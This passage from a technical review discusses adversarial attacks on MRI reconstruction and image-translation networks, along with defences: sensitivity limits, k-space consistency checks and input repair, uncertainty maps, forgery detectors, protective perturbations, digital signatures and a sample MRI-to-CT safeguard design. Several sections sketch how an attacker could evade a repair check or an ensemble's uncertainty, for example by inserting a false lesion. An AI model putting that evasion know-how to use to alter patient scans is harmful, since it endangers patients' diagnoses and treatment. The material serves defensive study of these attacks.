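Unrolled networks can apply the limit to the denoiser alone. The proof for SMUG works for any denoiser that stretches differences by at most $L$, and the bound becomes

$$C = \frac{\alpha\|A\|}{1-\alpha L} \qquad \text{if} \qquad \alpha L < 1$$

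With $\alpha = \|A\| = 1$, the overall amplification is at most 2 for $L = 0.5$ and at most 10 for $L = 0.9$. Unlike the smoothing guarantee, this bound can be useful at realistic settings if the developer can enforce the limit without making the denoiser ineffective.

Heckel and colleagues describe a related method, MOL, which repeats one network block until the image stops changing and limits that block's sensitivity locally. They say it has theoretical guarantees and is robust without performing worse. The local limit protects only while the images stay in the region where it holds, and a large enough perturbation could push them out.

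A softer version penalises sensitivity during training. For small noise of standard deviation $\sigma_w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|f(y+w)-x\|^2\right] \approx \|f(y)-x\|^2 + \sigma_w^2\|J\|_F^2$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values of the network's Jacobian. Jittering therefore already penalises sensitivity indirectly, and a developer can add the penalty explicitly instead. Krainovic and colleagues tried this on noisy greyscale photographs. The network was about as robust as with jittering and its images were less smooth, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower and each training epoch took four times as long. The penalty covers all directions together, so one very sensitive direction can survive if the others are stable. RobMedNAS imposes no limit at all and instead searches for architectures that happen to withstand an attack.

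### Using these defences on a GAN

None of these MRI experiments tested a GAN. Adversarial training and jittering change only the inputs and the training objective, so a developer can apply them to any GAN generator. Purification also needs no change to the generator. SMUG requires an unrolled network, so it doesn't work with DAGAN or pix2pix. The only type of smoothing their generators could use is whole-network smoothing, which gained less than 1 dB under attack on E2E-VarNet.

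A sensitivity limit meant to protect against adversarial inputs needs to apply to the generator, but some GANs apply one to the discriminator instead. The gradient penalty in a Wasserstein GAN, for example, constrains the discriminator, which helps training but does not stop the generator from amplifying a perturbation.

The closest evidence on GANs comes from outside medicine. Adversarial training did little to protect StarGAN from multi-step attacks. Bashkirova and colleagues added noise while training CycleGAN, a method similar to jittering, but they did not attack the trained model.

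#### Whether the adversarial loss works against them

There is a good reason to expect a conflict, at least with jittering. Suppose that half of all patients have a lesion that shifts the input by 0.01 in one direction and should change the output from 0 to 1. A network that is right for both groups needs an average slope of 100 between them. Now add training noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ in that direction, so that the two groups overlap. The output that minimises squared error is the probability of a lesion given the noisy input $a$:

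$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100(a-0.005)}}$$

The network's steepest slope is 25, so it is at least four times less sensitive. In exchange, its output shows the lesion at 62% strength in patients who have one and at 38% in patients who do not.

An adversarial loss may penalise these in-between outputs, as it may for barely measured lesions in reconstruction. This would make the transition from 0 to 1 steeper again and undo the effect of the noise. The pixel loss in pix2pix does not prevent this, because it uses absolute error. The median minimises absolute error, and in this example it jumps from 0 to 1 at $a = 0.005$ even without a discriminator. Replacing absolute error with squared error and reducing the weight of the adversarial loss should make jittering more effective, but the images would be blurrier.

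Adversarial training can make errors harder to notice if the discriminator also scores the generator's outputs for attacked inputs. The generator then learns to make those outputs look real. When it cannot recover the correct anatomy, it may replace an obvious artefact with a convincing false structure, which a radiologist is less likely to question. A discriminator that also receives the clean source scan could penalise some of these errors, but only where the source shows that the structure is wrong.

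## Detecting and preventing altered images

A hospital often cannot retrain a network it bought from a manufacturer, but it can check the network's inputs and outputs and protect the finished files.

### Comparing a reconstruction with its measurements

The simplest check on a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ calculates the measurements that this image would have produced and compares them with the recorded ones:

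$$\frac{\|A\hat{x}-y\|}{\|y\|}$$

A large mismatch between $A\hat{x}$ and the measured k-space data is a warning sign, but a small mismatch is much weaker evidence that the image is accurate, because an invented structure confined to the skipped k-space positions does not change $A\hat{x}$. Bhadra and colleagues call such structures "invisible" to the imaging system.

*Compressed Sensing MRI Reconstruction using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) notes that the adversarial loss alone does not tie the generator's output to the patient's data, so it adds one penalty for disagreement with the measurements and another for differences from the patient's complete scan. Comparing the output with the complete scan exposes invented structures during training, but a hospital that runs an accelerated examination has no complete scan to use.

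### Simulating a second scan

Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, test the skipped positions indirectly. Their scans record every fourth line of k-space plus 24 central lines. The check has four steps:

1. Reconstruct an image $\hat{x}_1$ from the recorded lines.
2. Simulate a new scan of $\hat{x}_1$, with the sampled lines outside the centre shifted by one position, and add a little noise.
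3. Reconstruct an image $\hat{x}_2$ from the simulated scan with the same network.
4. Compare $\hat{x}_2$ with the original measurements.

Outside the centre, the simulated scan contains only lines that the network had filled in. If it filled them in badly, the second reconstruction starts from bad data, and the error spreads to the lines that the scanner really recorded, where the hospital can measure it:

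$$\zeta_1=\frac{\|y-A\hat{x}_1\|}{\|y\|} \qquad \zeta_2=\frac{\|y-A\hat{x}_2\|}{\|y\|}$$

An unrolled network keeps $\zeta_1$ small with or without an attack, so Saberi and colleagues flag a scan when $\zeta_2-\zeta_1$ exceeds a threshold. Their plots show a clear gap between attacked and clean scans for both knees and brains, but the paper does not give detection or false-alarm rates. The threshold depends on the dataset, so a hospital would have to set it for its own scans. The comparison with total variation failed because the two methods disagreed even on clean scans, and this check avoids that problem by using the same network twice.

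#### Repairing the input

The main purpose of the work is to undo an attack rather than detect it. Let $u$ be the attacked input, here the zero-filled image, and let $y(u)$ be the k-space data that correspond to it. The repair searches for a small correction $r$ that makes the second reconstruction agree with the corrected data:

$$\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|y(u+r)-A\hat{x}_2(u+r)\|\right]$$

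The average covers the three possible shifts of the sampling pattern. The search works like PGD in reverse, taking steps that lower the inconsistency without changing the network's weights.

Saberi and colleagues tested the repair on MoDL, the unrolled network used in most of the SMUG experiments. PGD could change each value of the zero-filled image by up to 1% or 2% of the brightness range. The table gives the PSNR in decibels. Without a defence, PSNR for knee images was 16.30 dB at the 1% limit.

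| Defence | Knee, 1% | Knee, 2% | Brain, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMUG | 28.22 | 21.86 | 29.67 |
| Adversarial training | 33.99 | 30.91 | 34.03 |
| Repair | 35.14 | 33.25 | 36.41 |
| Repair and adversarial training | 36.57 | 33.42 | 35.63 |

The repair did better than either training method alone, especially at 2%, a budget neither method had used in training. When the repair had to estimate the attack's strength, its score on knees at 1% fell only to 34.72 dB. The repair also helped four other unrolled networks, though less consistently. E2E-VarNet's score, for example, rose from 24.24 to 29.52 dB.

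SMUG scores far worse here than in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, where it roughly matched adversarial training on brain scans. Saberi and colleagues retrained it with their own network and settings, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap supports the suspicion that the earlier tests made SMUG look better than it is.

Purification with a diffusion model also did poorly. In a separate knee experiment, it raised the PSNR only from 15.0 to 20.1 dB, even after the researchers retrained MoDL on purified images, while the repair reached 30.9 dB. They too attribute the poor result to the loss of aliasing that the reconstruction network relies on.

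The repair took 6.78 minutes and 21.3 GB of memory, compared with about 2.4 seconds and 0.7 GB for the adversarially trained network. On clean scans, it stopped after about one step without lowering image quality, so most of the extra computation is spent on attacked scans.

The method may also be useful without an attacker, because electrical faults can cause isolated spikes in k-space. Saberi and colleagues added 25 spikes, each at most 6% of the largest k-space value, and optimised their strengths to do the most damage. The zero-filled image looked unchanged, but the reconstruction had visible stripes. The repair removed the stripes and reached 33.22 dB.

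#### An attacker who knows about the repair

Saberi and colleagues also designed attacks on the repair itself. These maximise the error in the ordinary reconstruction plus a multiple of the inconsistency that remains after a fixed number of repair steps. The table gives the PSNR on 75 knee slices when the hospital runs the number of steps the attacker planned for, and when it continues until the repair converges. Convergence took 100 to 119 steps on average.

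| Attack | No repair | Same number of steps | Until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 16.16 | – | 34.69 |
| Planned for 10 steps | 19.23 | 29.47 | 34.34 |
| Planned for 25 steps | 19.32 | 32.79 | 34.16 |
| Planned for 50 steps | 19.96 | 33.39 | 34.14 |
| Planned for 100 steps | 21.02 | 33.78 | 34.01 |

Stopping after ten steps to save time lost about 5 dB, but the full repair lost less than 1 dB even when the attacker had the most information. The researchers also checked for useless gradients. PGD did more damage than a single-step attack, and a larger budget did more damage than a smaller one, as expected if the gradients are sound.

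They argue that an attack can evade the repair only if the two reconstructions agree, and that agreement means the network filled in the skipped lines correctly. But the reconstructions can also agree on an image that is wrong for the patient. If the perturbation $A(x'-x)$ adds a lesion to a healthy patient's data, an accurate network reconstructs $x'$, which contains the lesion. A simulated scan of $x'$ also contains it, so the second reconstruction shows the lesion again and matches the altered measurements. As a result, $\zeta_2-\zeta_1$ stays near zero and the repair leaves the lesion in place.

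An attacker could search for such cases by minimising

$$\|\hat{x}_1(u+\delta)-t^*\|^2+c\,(\zeta_2-\zeta_1)$$

where $t^*$ is the false image and $c$ sets the weight on evading the check. The adaptive attacks in the table try to increase the inconsistency, so they do not test this strategy. All the attacks in the study aimed for a large overall error, whereas Buğday and colleagues tried to insert a chosen detail.

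The repair could also remove real features, such as a faint lesion. It can change the input by as much as the attacker can, so if a lesion makes the two reconstructions disagree, the search may weaken the lesion's trace. Whole-image PSNR would hardly change, but a test on scans with annotated lesions would show whether this happens.

Saberi and colleagues note that the method does not extend naturally to networks without a data-consistency step. It therefore does not suit DAGAN, but it might work for a GAN that forces its output to match the measurements, such as the one by Mardani and colleagues.

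### Uncertainty in translated images

Image translation has no forward model that could simulate a second scan. CycleGAN's return generator is not a reliable substitute, because it can recover the source scan from a wrong translation by using traces hidden in that translation. A hospital can instead estimate how uncertain the translation is at each pixel.

*CHEM* (2025) describes a method that turns each pixel value into an interval. A small U-Net learns to predict the size of the error at each pixel from the main network's output. The developer calibrates the intervals on scans whose correct images are known, so that the intervals contain at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the true pixel values with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the calibration fails.

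The guarantee provides little assurance about small lesions. With $\alpha=0.1$, an average of 6,554 pixels in a 256 × 256 image may lie outside their intervals. A 10 × 10 lesion covers only 100 pixels, so the guarantee could hold even if the intervals missed every such lesion completely. The guarantee also assumes that new scans resemble the calibration scans, but scans altered by an attacker may not.

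Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their outputs differ at each pixel. This can expose a perturbation made for one of the models, but not a fault they all share. If every model learned from tumour patients' source scans and healthy people's target scans, they might all erase the same tumour and produce matching outputs.

#### Making a false output look certain

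An uncertainty map that depends only on the output image can easily miss an attack. If an attacker makes the translation network erase a tumour so well that the output matches a healthy brain, the small U-Net receives the same image as it would for a healthy patient and returns the same low uncertainty. The attacker does not need to know that the map exists. If the map also depends on the source scan, the attacker has to minimise the predicted uncertainty together with the original objective.

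Disagreement between models is harder to suppress, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the same output pixel by $c$ in each of $K$ models. For small perturbations the models are nearly linear. Let each model's gradient for that pixel have length $g$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity between any two of the gradients. The shortest perturbation that achieves this has length

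$$\|\delta\|=\frac{c}{g}\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

Changing the output of a single model requires a perturbation of length $c/g$. Making the same change in five models requires a perturbation 2.2 times as long if their gradients are unrelated ($\rho=0$), but only 1.3 times as long if $\rho=0.5$. In both cases, all five models show the same false change, so their disagreement does not rise.

Changing a 10 × 10 region in five models imposes 500 conditions, and the attacker can adjust 65,536 input pixels. A solution therefore usually exists, although it may exceed the perturbation budget. This is a linear estimate, not an experiment on real networks. It suggests that models with different training data and architectures protect better than five copies of one design, because their gradients are likely to be less alike. Keeping one model secret would also help.

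Uncertainty maps are still useful for accidental errors. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) recommends them to guide interpretation because hallucinations may not be entirely avoidable. It also suggests reconstructing several contrasts jointly, so that a false feature is less likely to appear in only one, but warns that features can leak from one contrast into another.

### Forgery detectors

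If someone edits the finished image, neither the reconstruction check nor the uncertainty map helps, because both apply before the edit. A forgery detector looks for traces the edit left in the pixels.

*Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024) uses a diffusion model to detect anomalies. It applies the denoising process to a suspect scan and looks for unusual changes, so it does not require training on forgeries. This could help detect forgeries made with new tools, although the method might also flag an unusual but genuine lesion.

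Amjad, Sajid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deep Learning Framework for Robust Detection of GAN-Induced Hallucinations*, trained a detector on labelled examples. They collected 10,000 images, 2,500 each of MRI, CT, X-ray and retinal photographs, and altered half of them using CycleGAN, StyleGAN2-ADA and pix2pixHD. The detector combines fine detail from a high-pass filter, texture statistics, and features from ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

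The detector classified 92.6% of 1,500 test images correctly, half of which were altered. The paper also reports 87.3% on "real-world GAN-modified images", but the source of these images is unclear because the paper says elsewhere that no public collection of real GAN-modified medical images exists. The main test used the same three GANs as the training data, so it does not show how well the detector would recognise images altered with other methods. Some of the alterations, such as colour shifts, are also unlike a forged tumour in a greyscale scan.

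Even 92.6% would be too low for routine screening. If the detector made errors equally often on real and altered images, it would raise false alarms about as often as the radiologists who judged synthetic X-rays did. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more forgeries.

A detector that looks for traces of GANs may also flag all the synthetic scans a hospital makes with its own translation GAN. A forger can adapt to the detector by using it as a second discriminator when training the forging GAN. Buğday and colleagues suggest training a hallucination detector on their attacked reconstructions, but an attacker could counter it in much the same way.

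### Perturbing scans to stop a forger

MITS-GAN, by Pasqualino and colleagues, alters genuine CT scans before a forger can reach them. Its generator receives a slice and random noise and produces a protected version $x_p$. A discriminator pushes $x_p$ to look like the original. Meanwhile, the training increases

$$\|M(x_p)-x_p\|^2$$

where $M$ is CT-GAN, the tool that adds or removes lung cancers, with its weights fixed. The aim is for CT-GAN to produce obvious artefacts when someone uses it on the protected scan. This is the same idea as perturbing photographs to disrupt face-editing GANs.

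The researchers used 888 lung scans, a fifth of them for testing, and compared MITS-GAN with TAFIM, a method designed for faces. The table gives PSNR and SSIM, measured against the original scan within the 32 × 32 square that CT-GAN edits.

| Method | After protection | After forgery |
|---|---|---|
| MITS-GAN | 26.7 dB / 0.992 | 11.3 dB / 0.740 |
| TAFIM | 18.9 dB / 0.972 | 18.5 dB / 0.866 |

MITS-GAN changed the original square less than TAFIM did and damaged the forgery more. But the results do not include CT-GAN's output on unprotected scans. Even a successful forgery differs from the original, because it adds or removes a tumour, so the table does not show how much of the 11.3 dB comes from the protection. Radiologists also did not judge whether the artefacts would make them suspicious.

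The protection may also do harm. The protected scan had a PSNR of 27.9 dB over the whole image, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4% of the brightness range. If that range is 4,000 HU, the error is 160 HU, about three times the difference between water and muscle. An error of that size could affect software that measures tissue density, although Pasqualino and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible and leave clinical validation to future work.

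The researchers tested the protection only against CT-GAN, the same tool it was trained against. A forger could retrain the tool on protected scans, filter out the perturbation first or use a diffusion model. The researchers suggest running the protection in the background after acquisition, but Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans before they reached the archive. A forger who intercepted a scan at that stage would receive it unprotected.

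### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature can show that a file has changed since it was signed, without anyone having to recognise the particular forgery. The scanner computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file still has the same hash and that the signature came from the secret key.

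A digital signature is computed from a hash of the image, and changing one pixel by a single grey level changes that hash. Checking the signature therefore reveals virtually any alteration made after signing, however small or convincing. The signature must also cover the patient's identity and the time of the examination, to prevent someone from attaching a genuine scan to the wrong patient. Ordinary processing, such as compression, also invalidates the signature, so the hospital has to keep the original or sign each new version.

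A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly this file, but not that the image is correct. If an attacker alters the k-space data before the scanner computes the image, the scanner signs a false image. An attacker who steals the key or controls the signing software can also produce a false image with a valid signature.

A digital signature on a synthetic image can reveal later changes to the image, but not errors that were there when it was signed. If a perturbed MRI scan makes a GAN misplace part of the skull, the service signs the image with that error, and the signature is still valid.

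A more useful record of a synthesized image would contain the hash of the source scan, the exact version of the model and the hash of the output, with one signature over all three. Since a typical translation GAN always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator could run it again. If the new output matches the stored one, any error came from the source scan or the model. If not, someone may have altered the image after synthesis. The investigator would need to use the same software and hardware settings, or allow for small rounding differences.

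### An example: an MRI-to-CT service

A hospital could combine these safeguards when it plans radiotherapy from MRI alone. The design below is an illustration, not a tested system.

| Step | Attack it addresses | Attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed input:** the scanner signs the MRI scan, and the service rejects a scan with an invalid signature | editing in the archive or on the network | changes made before signing, or a stolen key |
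| **Input check:** software compares contrast, noise and resolution with the training scans | unsuitable scans and crude perturbations | perturbations within the normal range |
| **Model:** the service runs a fixed, signed version that its developer has tested with PGD | replacement of the weights | a backdoor learned before signing |
| **Uncertainty check:** three differently trained models translate the scan, and the service measures their disagreement | a perturbation made for one model | a perturbation made for all three, or a shared bias |
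| **Retained source scan:** the service stores the signed MRI with the synthetic CT and a signed record of the model | editing of the synthetic CT | an error already present in the MRI or the model |
| **Human review:** a specialist compares the synthetic CT with the MRI | missing or displaced anatomy that the MRI shows | small, systematic errors in HU values |

If hospitals trained the model together, combining their updates by taking the median could limit the influence of one poisoned site. However, signing the finished weights would not remove a backdoor that survived this step.

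The service also needs a safe response to a warning. The simplest is to give the patient a conventional CT scan. Suppose the input check rejects 2% of clean scans, the uncertainty check rejects 3%, and the two make independent mistakes. The share of patients who need an extra scan is then

$$1-0.98\times0.97\approx 0.049$$

or about 20 in a department that treats 400 patients a year this way. The chances of missing an attack do not multiply like this, because an attacker who knows the design can optimise one perturbation to pass both checks.

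The hardest attack to stop would come from someone who controls the scanner's computer. They could perturb the MRI before it is signed, fit the perturbation to all three models and aim for a small error in bone density instead of a visible change in anatomy. Human reviewers would probably miss it. A second dose calculation that uses standard densities for bone, soft tissue and air instead of the predicted HU values could catch errors large enough to alter the treatment. The outlines of those tissues would have to come from the MRI, not the synthetic CT.
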